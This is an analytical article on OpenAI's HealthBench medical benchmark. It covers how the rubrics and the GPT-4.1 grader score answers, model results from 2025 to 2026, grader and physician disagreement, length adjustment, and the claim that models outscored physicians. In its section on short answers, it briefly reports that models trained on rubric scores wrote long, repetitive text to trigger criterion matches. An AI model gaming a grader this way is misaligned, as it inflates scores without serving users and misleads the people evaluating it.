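# OpenAI's HealthBench results and its comparisons of AI models with physicians

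## How HealthBench turns an answer into a score

HealthBench tests how well AI models answer questions about health. OpenAI released it with results on 12 May 2025 and made the data and code public. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reported that the company considered many earlier tests unrealistic, poorly checked against medical opinion, or too easy to measure further progress. The DAIR.AI Academy's summary, *HealthBench*, lists scores of 16% for OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 Turbo, 32% for its GPT-4o and 60% for its o3. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* also reported claims that a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, beat GPT-4o at a fraction of the cost, and that the newest models outscored physicians who wrote answers themselves. How much these claims mean depends on what the score measures.

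### The conversations and the criteria

HealthBench consists of 5,000 conversations, each ending with a message from a member of the public or a health worker. The model under test writes the next reply. Most of the conversations are synthetic. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests that includes HealthBench, reports that a language model generated them from lists written by physicians, and that they were then filtered for relevance, realism and consistency. Others came from people trying to make models fail, or started from search queries.

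*Dissecting HealthBench* (Liu and Liu, 2025) reports that the conversations average 107.5 words, and a quarter have 18 words or fewer. About 85% are in English, and the rest are in 31 other languages. The most common conditions are allergic reactions and dehydration, which is closer to what people ask chatbots about than to what doctors see in clinics.

OpenAI recruited 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, and they wrote 48,562 criteria. Each criterion is a statement that an answer either meets or does not meet, such as "Mentions fluid resuscitation", and carries between -10 and +10 points. Points are positive if the criterion describes something a good answer contains and negative if it describes a fault. The criteria for one conversation form its rubric, and the median rubric has 11. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used the rubrics to grade Google's AI Overviews on 3,474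 of the conversations. It counted 28,962 criteria in those rubrics for content to include and 12,218 for content to avoid.

Each conversation belongs to one of seven themes. The counts below come from Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a version of the test that the UK AI Security Institute hosts.

| Theme | What it tests | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Global health | Fitting advice to local resources and diseases | 1,097 |
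| Responding under uncertainty | Hedging where the facts or the evidence are unclear | 1,071 |
| Expertise-tailored communication | Matching the language to a layperson or a professional | 919 |
| Context seeking | Noticing missing information and asking for it | 594 |
| Emergency referrals | Recognising emergencies and sending people to care | 482 |
| Health data tasks | Summarising notes, drafting documents, reading results | 477 |
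| Response depth | Giving the right amount of detail | 360 |

Each criterion also belongs to one of five axes, according to the quality it measures. Completeness, meaning the answer leaves out nothing important, accounts for 39% of the criteria. Accuracy accounts for 33%, and context awareness, which includes asking for missing details, for 16%. Communication quality accounts for 8% and instruction following for 4%. These are percentages of criteria, not points, but they give a fair idea of what the test rewards. A short answer can contain no errors and still miss most of the completeness criteria.

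### From verdicts to points

In OpenAI's 2025 results, the grader, the AI model that applies the criteria, was GPT-4.1. It takes one criterion at a time, reads it with the conversation and the answer, and returns a short explanation and a verdict of true or false. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reprints the grader's instructions. If a criterion has several parts, the answer must satisfy all of them, but it need not include the examples that a criterion lists. An answer that names cramps as a side effect of iron tablets therefore meets a criterion that mentions "side effects such as nausea, vomiting, and constipation". A negative criterion is "met" when the answer commits the fault it describes.

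The score for one conversation is then a simple fraction:

conversation score = points of all criteria met, including negative ones ÷ total positive points in the rubric

Inspect Evals illustrates the method with an invented case of a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes who is about to start insulin, fears needles and worries about low blood sugar. The table applies the case's six criteria to four hypothetical answers.

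| Criterion | Points | Useful but too technical | Correct but terse | Thorough, with an invented fact | Invented fact only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why the patient needs insulin | +5 | met | met | met | |
| Explains how to monitor safely | +7 | met | | met | |
| Addresses the fear of needles | +6 | | | met | |
| Advises consulting a clinician about the dose | +4 | | | met | |
| Fabricates clinical information | -8 | | | met | met |
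| Is overly complex and technical | -2 | met | | | |
| **Points earned, of 22** | | 10 | 5 | 14 | -8 |
| **Score** | | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.64 | -0.36 |

The thorough answer scores 0.64 despite containing a fabrication, while the terse answer, which has no errors, scores 0.23. Points earned on some criteria can offset failures on others, and Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *ClinConsensus* that HealthBench sets no minimum an answer must reach. A dangerous statement therefore only lowers the score by the points assigned to it.

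Negative scores also occur with real rubrics. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a conversation in which a clinician asks about a haemophilia patient who is still bleeding into a joint while their blood pressure falls. The rubric awards 10 points for telling the clinician to call for help in the first sentence or two, deducts 10 for failing to send them for emergency help, and awards 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor. The assistant under test, a product of the company Synduct, mentioned fluids but didn't tell the clinician to call for help or specify a dose. It earned -3 of 25 points on those four criteria, or -0.12, because leaving out the call for help both lost it the 10 available points and triggered the 10-point deduction.

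The HealthBench score is the average of the scores for all conversations, each weighted equally regardless of how many criteria its rubric contains. If this average is below zero, the published score is zero, but negative scores for individual conversations are not raised to zero before averaging. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) gives the calculation in this form.

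A model's score can depend on whether the floor of zero is applied before or after averaging. Suppose a test had just two conversations, with scores of 0.45 and -0.36. OpenAI's method gives an average of about 0.05. A program that raised the negative score to zero before averaging would report 0.23. The pseudocode that Ravichandran and colleagues print does this, so if Synduct computed its own results that way, they are higher than OpenAI's method would make them. The floor can also hide how badly a model did. On a set of 119 difficult mental-health conversations, Flathers and colleagues report a score of 0.000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, with a confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.000. The interval has no width, as one would expect if the average was well below zero before the floor was applied.

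### Hard, Consensus and worst-at-k

OpenAI also released two smaller versions of the test. HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 conversations chosen because models did badly on them. This selection guaranteed low scores for the models of the time, and the subset mainly serves to leave room for later models to improve. HealthBench Consensus uses only 34 criteria, which several physicians validated, and covers the 3,671 conversations to which at least one of these criteria applies. The criteria test important behaviours such as sending a user to emergency care.

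A model's score differs greatly between versions of HealthBench. In a chart that OpenAI published for its gpt-oss models, o3 scores 59.8% on the full test, 31.6% on Hard and 92.8% on Consensus.

An average can also hide an occasional very bad answer, since a model may answer the same question differently each time. Worst-at-k measures this by taking the lowest score expected among k answers by one model to the same conversation, averaged over conversations. If a model answers a question three times and scores 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, its worst-at-1 is the ordinary average, 0.60. For worst-at-2, the lowest scores in the three possible pairs are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 0.53. Worst-at-3 is 0.50. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) uses the same measure on a different test, with ten answers to each of 60 cases.

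According to the DAIR.AI Academy's summary, o3's worst-at-16 score, which counts only the worst of 16 answers to the same question, was a third lower than its average. That puts the worst-at-16 score at about 0.40. The measure matters because 16 different users may well ask the same question, and one of them would get the worst answer.

### How OpenAI checked the grader

All these numbers depend on GPT-4.1 applying the criteria much as a physician would. To check this, OpenAI had 186 physicians grade model answers against the 34 consensus criteria. They gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 combinations of a conversation, an answer and a criterion.

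OpenAI measured the grader's agreement with physicians using macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the labels "met" and "not met". F1 for "met" is the harmonic mean of two proportions: the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that physicians also gave, and the share of physicians' "met" verdicts that the grader also gave. It is low if either proportion is low. Simple percentage agreement would be a poor measure because physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met. *MAM-AI* (2026), which compared several graders on part of these data, points out that a grader can do well on simple agreement by marking every criterion as met. Such a grader would be right 77% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only about 0.44.

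GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the check on 3,000 of the cases and got 0.707. Physicians do no better by this measure. *MeditronFO* (2026) compared each physician's verdicts with those of colleagues on the same case and found a macro F1 of 0.672. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites OpenAI's range of 55–75% agreement, both between physicians and between the model and physicians.

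So GPT-4.1 is about as good a stand-in for a physician as another physician is, at least on the consensus criteria, which are the ones OpenAI checked. But most of the grading uses other criteria. In the 3,474 conversations that *Does the Citation Matter?* used, only 15% of the criteria were consensus criteria. Physicians wrote each of the rest for one specific conversation. Those criteria tend to be about specific facts, which may make them easier or harder to grade, and OpenAI's check doesn't show which.

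Scores also depend on the grader. Flathers and colleagues had three models, each from a different company, grade the same answers by 20 models. The three graders ranked the 20 almost identically, but the most lenient gave average scores about 0.12 higher than the strictest. Two published scores could therefore differ by that much solely because they came from different graders.

### How often physicians disagree

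Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases and agreed on the other 77.5%. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, because two people who labelled at random, each saying "met" 77% of the time, would agree in about 65% of cases.

The study then divided the variance in "met" and "not met" verdicts by source. Differences between physicians, some of whom are stricter than others, explained 2.4% of it. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The other 81.8% was specific to the case, so removing a few harsh graders or rewording a few vague criteria would do little to reduce it. Some of this remainder may be chance, since a physician might give a different verdict on another day. No physician graded the same case twice, so chance cannot be separated from real differences of opinion. In 94.1% of cases there were only two graders, so a majority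 vote could not settle a disagreement.

Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Where the medicine itself was uncertain, they disagreed on 13.4%. These results suggest that fuller descriptions of the patient would reduce disagreement somewhat, although this factor explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

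Scattered disagreement of this kind has less effect on the HealthBench score because unrelated errors in single verdicts largely cancel out over 5,000 conversations. A consistent bias in the grader, such as toward a certain style of answer, would still skew the score.

### What a score of 0.60 does not mean

A score of 0.60 means that answers earned an average of 60% of the available points after deductions, not that 60% of the answers were correct. As the insulin example shows, a correct answer can score far below 0.60, and an answer containing a fabrication can score above it.

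In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well the score registers medical errors. They took o3's answers to a sample of 500 conversations, on which the model scored 0.61. Another AI model then made copies of the answers, each differing from the original only by a single clinical error, such as a wrong dose. Clinical reviewers looked at 117 of the pairs, and in 80.3% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Even so, the most common result was a tie in score between the original and the altered copy. With a tie counted as half a win, the original won 59.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

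The rubrics caught an error mainly when a criterion covered the fact that had been changed. Wrong doses and numerical thresholds were among the errors they caught least often, although the reviewers largely agreed that these errors mattered. Farrow and colleagues planted the errors deliberately and did not verify that the original answers were free of mistakes, so their experiment does not estimate how often o3 is wrong. It does show that an answer could contain an error of this kind without receiving a lower score.

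HealthBench involves no patients, and nobody acted on the advice, so a score of 0.60 does not mean that 60% of patients were well served. The score covers one reply to a conversation that a language model most likely wrote. Liu and Liu add that such short exchanges leave out follow-up visits and handovers between specialists. Flathers and colleagues, who work in psychiatry, caution that the scores measure adherence to a rubric and are not evidence that a model is safe or effective for mental-health support.

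## Model scores from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o3, and their cost

When OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025, it published scores for its own models and several competitors' models. Its newest model, o3, came first with 60%. The table combines those results with the scores on HealthBench Hard and HealthBench Consensus. Most of the figures for OpenAI's models come from OpenAI's chart for its gpt-oss models. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score comes from the DAIR.AI Academy, Grok 3's from The Decoder, and those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Inspect Evals.

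| Model | Developer | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | OpenAI | 16% | – | – |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | OpenAI | 32% | 0.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 35% | 2% | 88% |
| o3-mini | OpenAI | 38% | 4.0% | 91.1% |
| o1 | OpenAI | 42% | 7.9% | 91.5% |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 50% | 17.5% | 91.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 52% | 19% | 92% |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 54% | – | – |
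| o3 | OpenAI | 60% | 31.6% | 92.8% |

GPT-4o scored 16 points more than GPT-3.5 Turbo, and o3 scored 28 points more than GPT-4o. The 28-point gain took about eight months, from August 2024 to April 2025. Each gain roughly doubled the score, but o3 closed a larger share of the remaining gap to the maximum. GPT-4o closed 19% of the 84-point gap left by GPT-3.5 Turbo, and o3 closed 41% of the 68-point gap left by GPT-4o.

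The models whose names start with "o" are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They account for all of the gain after GPT-4o in OpenAI's part of the table, but reasoning doesn't guarantee a high score, since the small reasoning model o3-mini got only 38%. A few months later, GPT-5-main, which answers without a long chain of thought, scored 54.3% in OpenAI's chart for its GPT-5 models.

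Competing models were not far behind o3. According to the news site TechRound, o3 did especially well at spotting emergencies and asking users for missing details, while Grok 3 was slightly ahead on some checks that depended on context. Gemini 2.5 Pro was accurate but lost points for incomplete answers in complex cases.

### Difficult conversations and worst answers

GPT-4o's score of 0.0% on Hard is probably the floor of zero rather than its true average. If its average was below zero, it trailed o3 by more than 31.6 points. Part of that gap comes from how OpenAI selected the subset. The better models are also further apart on Hard. Gemini 2.5 Pro trailed o3 by 8 points on the full test and by about 13 on Hard. o3, the best model at the time, earned less than a third of the available points on Hard.

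The improvement on Consensus looks much smaller, from 88.7% for GPT-4o to 92.8% for o3, because GPT-4o already met most of the consensus criteria. The shortfall still fell by about a third, from 11.3 points to 7.2. That is a worthwhile improvement in behaviours that several physicians considered important, but it can't account for a 28-point rise on the full test. Most of that rise must have come from the criteria that physicians wrote for single conversations. Many of those give points for including a particular piece of information, so a model can gain a lot of points by being more thorough without becoming much better at recognising emergencies.

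The worst-at-16 score measures reliability using the worst of a model's 16 answers. o3's worst answers score about 0.40, slightly below o1's average of 0.42 but above GPT-4o's average. The fair comparison with GPT-4o would use its own worst answers, which would score lower than its average. The Decoder reported that OpenAI saw major improvements in worst-case performance and acknowledged that more work was needed.

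### Better answers for less money

OpenAI also claimed that GPT-4.1 nano outscored the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and was 25 times cheaper. TechRound wrote that it cost about 25 times less "per query". The Decoder reported the ratio without giving the prices or answer lengths behind it.

The distinction between price and cost per query matters because developers charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. They set one price for the tokens a model reads and another for those it writes:

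cost of an answer = tokens read × reading price + tokens written × writing price

If GPT-4.1 nano's prices per token are a 25th of GPT-4o's, its answers cost a 25th as much only when both models read and write the same number of tokens. If the cost of reading is negligible, a nano answer twice as long as GPT-4o's would cost 2/25 as much, and one five times as long would cost a fifth as much. Neither model writes a hidden chain of thought, so nano is unlikely to write enough extra to cancel the saving. It is therefore safe to say that nano was much cheaper, though the exact ratio for a health question is uncertain.

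GPT-4.1 nano only had to score above 32% to beat GPT-4o, far below the 60% scored by o3, the best model available. A clinic that switched to nano would have got roughly the quality of the previous year's leading model at a low price.

Later models reduced the trade-off between low cost and high scores. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so their cost depends on the user's hardware or hosting company. GPT-5-thinking-mini is a smaller version of GPT-5-thinking. The table compares these models with the earlier ones, using data from OpenAI's charts.

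| Model | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 0.0% | 88.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42.5% | 10.8% | 82.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 57.6% | 30.0% | 90.0% |
| o3 | 59.8% | 31.6% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 64.1% | 40.3% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 67.2% | 46.2% | 95.7% |

On the full test, gpt-oss-120b came within about two points of o3, and GPT-5-thinking-mini beat o3 on all three versions. The smaller gpt-oss-20b scored 10 points more than GPT-4o on the full test but 6 points less on Consensus, where its shortfall was 17.4 points and GPT-4o's was 11.3. Consensus tests behaviours that physicians agreed were important, so someone choosing a cheap model by its overall score would have picked one that failed on those behaviours more often than GPT-4o.

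All four newer models in this table reason before they answer, and developers normally charge for the chain of thought as output. A model with a low price per token can therefore have a fairly high cost per answer. The scores show that smaller models caught up in quality, but calculating how much a health answer from each of them cost would require token counts.

In June 2026, OpenAI reported in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* that GPT-5.5 Instant, a model available to free users, performed comparably to the company's frontier Thinking models on its most challenging health evaluations. OpenAI based this claim on an aggregate of several tests, including HealthBench Professional.

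The HealthBench scores that OpenAI had published for the model don't fit this claim well. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), a safety report from May, reports scores of 51.4 on the full test and 22.9 on Hard for the free model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, reports scores of 56.5 and 31.5 for the Thinking version of GPT-5.5. Both cards adjust for answer length in the same way. The two models are nearly level only on Consensus, at 94.7 and 95.6, and the gap on HealthBench Professional is wider than the one on Hard. Other tests in the aggregate, or changes to the models between the measurements, might explain the discrepancy.

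### Reruns with other graders

Inspect Evals repeated parts of HealthBench using GPT-4o-mini as the grader instead of GPT-4.1. It ran GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o on all 5,000 conversations and the other models on 250.

| Model | Conversations in rerun | OpenAI's score | Rerun score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5,000 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 5,000 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 250 | 0.35 | 0.387 |
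| o1 | 250 | 0.42 | 0.398 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 250 | 0.52 | 0.466 |
| o3 | 250 | 0.60 | 0.505 |

The models ranked in the same order, but their scores were closer together. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained 6 points and o3 lost almost 10. The smaller versions of the test show the same pattern. On Hard, where OpenAI had reported very low scores, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 0.02 to 0.205 and o1 from 0.08 to 0.180. On Consensus, where scores had been high, the shortfalls of Claude, o1 and Gemini grew from 8–12 points to 19–22.

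A grader that makes more random mistakes would have this effect, because most of its mistakes would credit unmet criteria in weak answers and deny credit for met criteria in strong ones. Inspect Evals compared GPT-4o-mini with two other small models on the physicians' verdicts and found no significant difference, but that comparison did not include GPT-4.1. Other differences may have contributed. For example, the rerun used a later version of Gemini because Google had withdrawn the one OpenAI tested.

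The gain from GPT-4o to o3 is 28 points in OpenAI's figures and 18.5 in the rerun. The standard error for o3 is 2.1 points, so sampling error alone would allow a gain of roughly 14 to 23 points, which still excludes 28. The comparison isn't exact, because GPT-4o answered all the conversations and o3 answered only 250.

The lower figure is not necessarily more accurate, because a noisier grader would understate real differences between models. Farrow and colleagues scored o3 at 0.61, which they describe as consistent with OpenAI's result of about 0.60. So o3's score is reproducible, and o3 beat GPT-4o by a wide margin with either grader. The size of that margin depends partly on the grader, so "28 points" is best read as the margin on HealthBench as OpenAI graded it.

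### Whether the test favours OpenAI's models

The first version of *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared three general-purpose models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two AI tools made for clinicians. It used GPT-4.1 to grade their answers to a sample of 500 HealthBench conversations. On physician-consensus criteria, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 97.0%, Google's Gemini 3 Pro 90.5% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 87.7%. The two clinical tools scored about 75%. Reviewers for *Nature Medicine* raised the problem that OpenAI had written HealthBench, supplied the grader and made the top-scoring model.

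In the published *Peer Review File*, one reviewer called this arrangement "epistemic circularity". A company that trains its models toward a certain idea of a good answer may build the same idea into its rubrics and its grader. Its models would then have an advantage, especially on subjective qualities such as communication and handling uncertainty. This objection could apply even if GPT-5 had never seen the test. Another reviewer thought it very likely that OpenAI had used its inside knowledge of HealthBench while developing later models. Neither reviewer presented direct evidence of an advantage, but the paper's first version had no physician ratings that could have ruled one out.

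In response, Vishwanath and colleagues replaced the single grader with a majority vote of three models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They also added a test that didn't depend on HealthBench, using 100 questions that clinicians at the hospital system NYU Langone had asked an internal GPT-based assistant during routine care. Twelve US physicians rated the answers from six AI systems without knowing which system had produced them. Three physicians rated each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity.

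| System | Average physician rating, of 4 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

The ratings support the paper's main conclusion that general-purpose models did better than the clinical tools, but they are weaker evidence that OpenAI leads. GPT-5.2 had the highest HealthBench score in the revised paper even with the three-company panel, yet the blinded physicians rated it about the same as its two main rivals, with no significant difference. Two of the three graders came from other companies, so bias in GPT-4.1 can't fully explain GPT-5.2's lead on HealthBench. The rubrics may suit OpenAI's models. GPT-5.2 may also be better at the mostly consumer-oriented questions in HealthBench but no better at questions from hospital clinicians.

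The physicians' ratings are not precise enough to decide between these explanations. Agreement between raters on individual answers was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.10 to 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Most disagreements were by a single point, but the averages of the top three systems differed by only about a tenth of a point. The reviewer who raised the circularity objection called the panel a reasonable fix, but wanted the physicians' ratings to be the main evidence and HealthBench a supplement.

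The objection is stronger for comparisons between companies than for the rise from 16% to 60%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and o3 are all OpenAI models, so a general preference for the company's style would have helped each of them. That preference would inflate the rise only if o3 matched the rubrics' style more closely than the earlier models did, for instance because OpenAI had trained it with similar rubrics. Any advantage also had limits, since Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored higher in the 2025 ranking than o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released weeks earlier.

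### Scores in 2026

OpenAI's 2026 system cards adjust HealthBench scores for length. The company acknowledges that a longer answer has more chances to meet positive criteria, even when the extra text is of little use to the reader. To estimate the effect, it ran several of its models at different settings for how much they write. An answer of 2,000 characters gets no adjustment on the full test. Every additional 500 characters costs 2.99 points, and shorter answers gain points at the same rate:

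adjusted score = unadjusted score - 2.99 × (average length - 2,000) ÷ 500

GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 with answers averaging 2,313 characters, and the length adjustment lowers that by 1.9 points to 56.5. The adjustment rate is 3.92 points on Hard and 0.20 on Consensus, which fits the idea that length mainly helps with the more specific criteria. The scores below are from the two 2026 cards. In late September, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores, which it had first measured with a faulty configuration.

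| Model | Average length, characters | Unadjusted | Adjusted | Hard, adjusted | Consensus, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 1,922 | 50.9 | 51.4 | 22.9 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 | 31.5 | 95.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 | 33.1 | 95.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 | 36.6 | 95.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 977 | 47.1 | 53.2 | 30.1 | 96.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1,255 | 50.0 | 54.5 | 31.4 | 95.9 |

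GPT-6 Astra's 58.3 is lower than GPT-5-thinking's 67.2 and the 59.8 that OpenAI reported for o3 in 2025, but this doesn't mean that the newer model gives worse health answers. By May 2026 OpenAI had also changed its implementation of the test and recomputed the scores of earlier models, so even the unadjusted figures are not comparable with those from 2025. Neither card includes o3, so its score has no equivalent on the new scale.

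The 2025 scores were not adjusted for length, so longer answers may have contributed to the rise that year. If o3's answers had been 1,000 characters longer than GPT-4o's, length would account for about 6 of the 28 points between them, at the rate OpenAI estimated in 2026. This figure is rough because OpenAI estimated that rate with other models.

Progress on the full test has been slow among the 2026 models. GPT-6 Astra scored 1.5 points lower than GPT-5.5 before the adjustment and 1.8 points higher after it. It gained 5.1 points on Hard but did not improve on Consensus. OpenAI believes HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the best models, a level above which score differences reflect grading errors and disagreements more than answer quality. OpenAI now recommends HealthBench Professional for measuring further progress.

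The score still depends on answer length. GPT-6 Sol's answers were about 45% shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and its unadjusted score was 8.5 points lower. The length adjustment made up for more than half of that loss, although OpenAI notes that such short answers fall outside the range it used to set the adjustment rate. On Consensus, GPT-6 Sol had the highest score in the table.

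## The 2025 experiment with physician-written answers

OpenAI's claim that its newest models outscored physicians comes from an experiment in which physicians wrote replies to HealthBench conversations. One group wrote without AI help. A second group first saw answers from GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early version of o1, and could use or improve them. A third group could do the same with answers from GPT-4.1 and o3. Inspect Evals lists the scores.

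| Who produced the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Unaided physicians | 0.13 |
| Physicians shown answers from September 2024 models (GPT-4o, o1-preview) | 0.31 |
| Physicians shown answers from April 2025 models (GPT-4.1, o3) | 0.48 |
| The April 2025 models alone | 0.49 |

The dates in the table are those of the models and only identify which answers the physicians saw. The Decoder wrote of "early tests from September 2024" and of results that had shifted by April 2025, as if OpenAI had run the experiment twice.

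Inspect Evals gives no score for the older models alone. Neither it nor The Decoder reports how many physicians wrote answers, how many conversations they answered, or how long their answers were. The 262 physicians in OpenAI's announcement helped build the test, so that number doesn't show how many wrote answers.

### What each comparison supports

OpenAI's results include three claims, each based on a different comparison: the newer models outscored unaided physicians, physicians improved the older models' answers, and physicians did not improve the newer models' answers.

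The newer models scored 0.36 higher than unaided physicians, a gap too large to be a sampling accident. In Inspect Evals' rerun, o3's average over 250 conversations had a standard error of 0.021. If answers in the experiment varied about as much, the standard error of the difference would be only about 0.07 even with 50 conversations per group. It is less clear what the score measures. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.16 on the full test, so if the score directly measured medical ability, practising physicians would rank slightly below a model that was already outdated in 2025. The physicians may have answered a harder set of conversations, but more likely the rubrics give points for something that physicians don't normally put in a written reply.

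The Decoder and the law firm Epstein Becker & Green (2025), in the *National Law Review*, report that physicians improved the older models' answers, but neither gives the size of the improvement. Showing an improvement requires comparing 0.31 with the score of those answers before the physicians saw them. The rise from 0.13 to 0.31 is a different comparison. A physician who copied a model's answer word for word would receive the model's score, so most of that rise could be the models' work. GPT-4o's slightly higher score of 0.32 on the full test doesn't show that physicians added nothing, because the experiment also used answers from o1-preview and may have covered different conversations.

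With the newer models, physicians scored 0.48 and the models alone scored 0.49, which is not evidence that physicians made the answers worse. Both figures are rounded, so the true difference could be anywhere from almost zero to almost 0.02. Even if each group had answered all 5,000 conversations, the margin of error on the difference between two independent averages would be about 0.013. With 250 conversations it would be about 0.06, so physicians could have raised or lowered scores by several hundredths without a detectable difference in the averages. Comparing each edited answer with its original would be more precise, but the published figures don't include this comparison.

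An average can also hide edits that cancel out. For example, a physician might gain points by adding a missing warning to one answer, then lose points by cutting three paragraphs from another. The result supports only the conclusion that having these physicians revise answers from GPT-4.1 and o3 did not noticeably raise the average HealthBench score.

The 0.49 combines answers from o3 and GPT-4.1, and it also differs from the 0.60 that OpenAI reported for o3 alone on the full test. If each model had supplied half the answers and o3 had averaged 0.60, GPT-4.1 would have averaged 0.38, but it is not known how many answers each model supplied or for which conversations. The difference between 0.60 and 0.48 therefore doesn't show that physicians lowered o3's score by 12 points.

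### Why short answers score badly

The models scored 0.49 and the physicians 0.13, and The Decoder's headline came close to "Models beat doctors." The same article also reported OpenAI's caveat that physicians don't normally write chat-style answers to medical questions. A physician usually talks to and examines the patient, and can correct a misunderstanding a minute later. In the experiment, the physician had to put everything into one written message, as chatbots routinely do.

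HealthBench's scoring penalizes this difference heavily. The terse but correct insulin answer in the first section scored 0.23. Completeness is the largest of the five axes, and about 70% of the criteria counted in *Does the Citation Matter?* describe content to include. A physician who writes three correct sentences gets no points for avoiding faults.

Accuracy scores can also depend on completeness, because an accuracy criterion can require the answer to include something. In Inspect Evals' insulin example, explaining why the patient needs insulin is an accuracy criterion worth five points. A physician who skips the explanation, perhaps because the patient's own doctor has already recommended insulin, loses those points without having written anything inaccurate. Completeness could therefore still help explain the OpenAI chart, reproduced by The Decoder, in which GPT-4.1 and o3 matched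 or exceeded physicians on all five axes, including accuracy.

DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, found that answers supplied with HealthBench as "ideal" often fall short of its completeness standard. They selected 1,281 single-message conversations in English from users who were not health professionals, and had GPT-4.1 check each ideal answer against the positive criteria. In 77% of cases, the answer met fewer than three-quarters of those criteria. The study doesn't identify who wrote the ideal answers, so it doesn't directly measure physicians, but it does show that a rubric can require much more than what someone considered a good reply.

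DeLucia and colleagues also applied a different definition of completeness to MedExpert, a set of 540 model answers for which clinicians had rated each omission by the harm it could cause. They counted an answer as complete if its omissions were at worst mild, meaning that they required no action, and 34% of the answers were incomplete. The two percentages come from different sets of answers, so the difference between them does not measure the effect of the definition. Still, a physician whose omissions were all mild would meet the MedExpert standard and could lose many points on HealthBench.

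Conventions about length also vary between settings. *MedRealMM* (2026), a test based on Chinese online consultations, includes length limits in its rubrics because the platform JD Health restricts the length of each message to keep physicians concise. A physician used to such a platform would have learned to write short answers, which do poorly on HealthBench.

Developers who train models on rubric scores have also seen pressure toward longer answers. *Baichuan-M2* (2025) reports that its model's answers tended to "cover everything", so the developers added a length penalty. In *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026), models produced long, repetitive text to trigger matches with the criteria. However, training on rubrics does not always lengthen answers. *Health-SCORE* (2026) found that training on human-written rubrics shortened the average answer from 683 tokens to 425. Rubrics reward coverage,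 and a wordy model can sometimes cover more while writing less.

Length alone probably can't explain the whole 36-point gap. In 2026, OpenAI estimated that scores on the full HealthBench test rise by 2.99 points for every 500 characters added. At that rate, a 36-point gap would require a difference of about 6,000 characters, which is more than the length of a typical model answer. But the estimate comes from models whose answers were already fairly full. The first few sentences of an answer usually carry more of its content than the last few, so scores should fall faster per character removed when answers are very short.

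Effort also affects the scores, because a model can produce several paragraphs in seconds, while a physician has to decide whether each further precaution is worth typing. The 0.36 gap therefore mixes medical judgement with how much the writer chose to cover and how much work they put in. Separating these would require knowing at least how long the physicians' answers were and how much time they had. The models' greater coverage is a real advantage for a user who wants a thorough written explanation, but it is different from an advantage in diagnosing or treating patients.

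### Whether the score would register errors

In the planted-error experiment described in the first section, Farrow and colleagues found that the score often fails to reflect mistakes. Physicians therefore can't reliably make up for covering less by making fewer mistakes.

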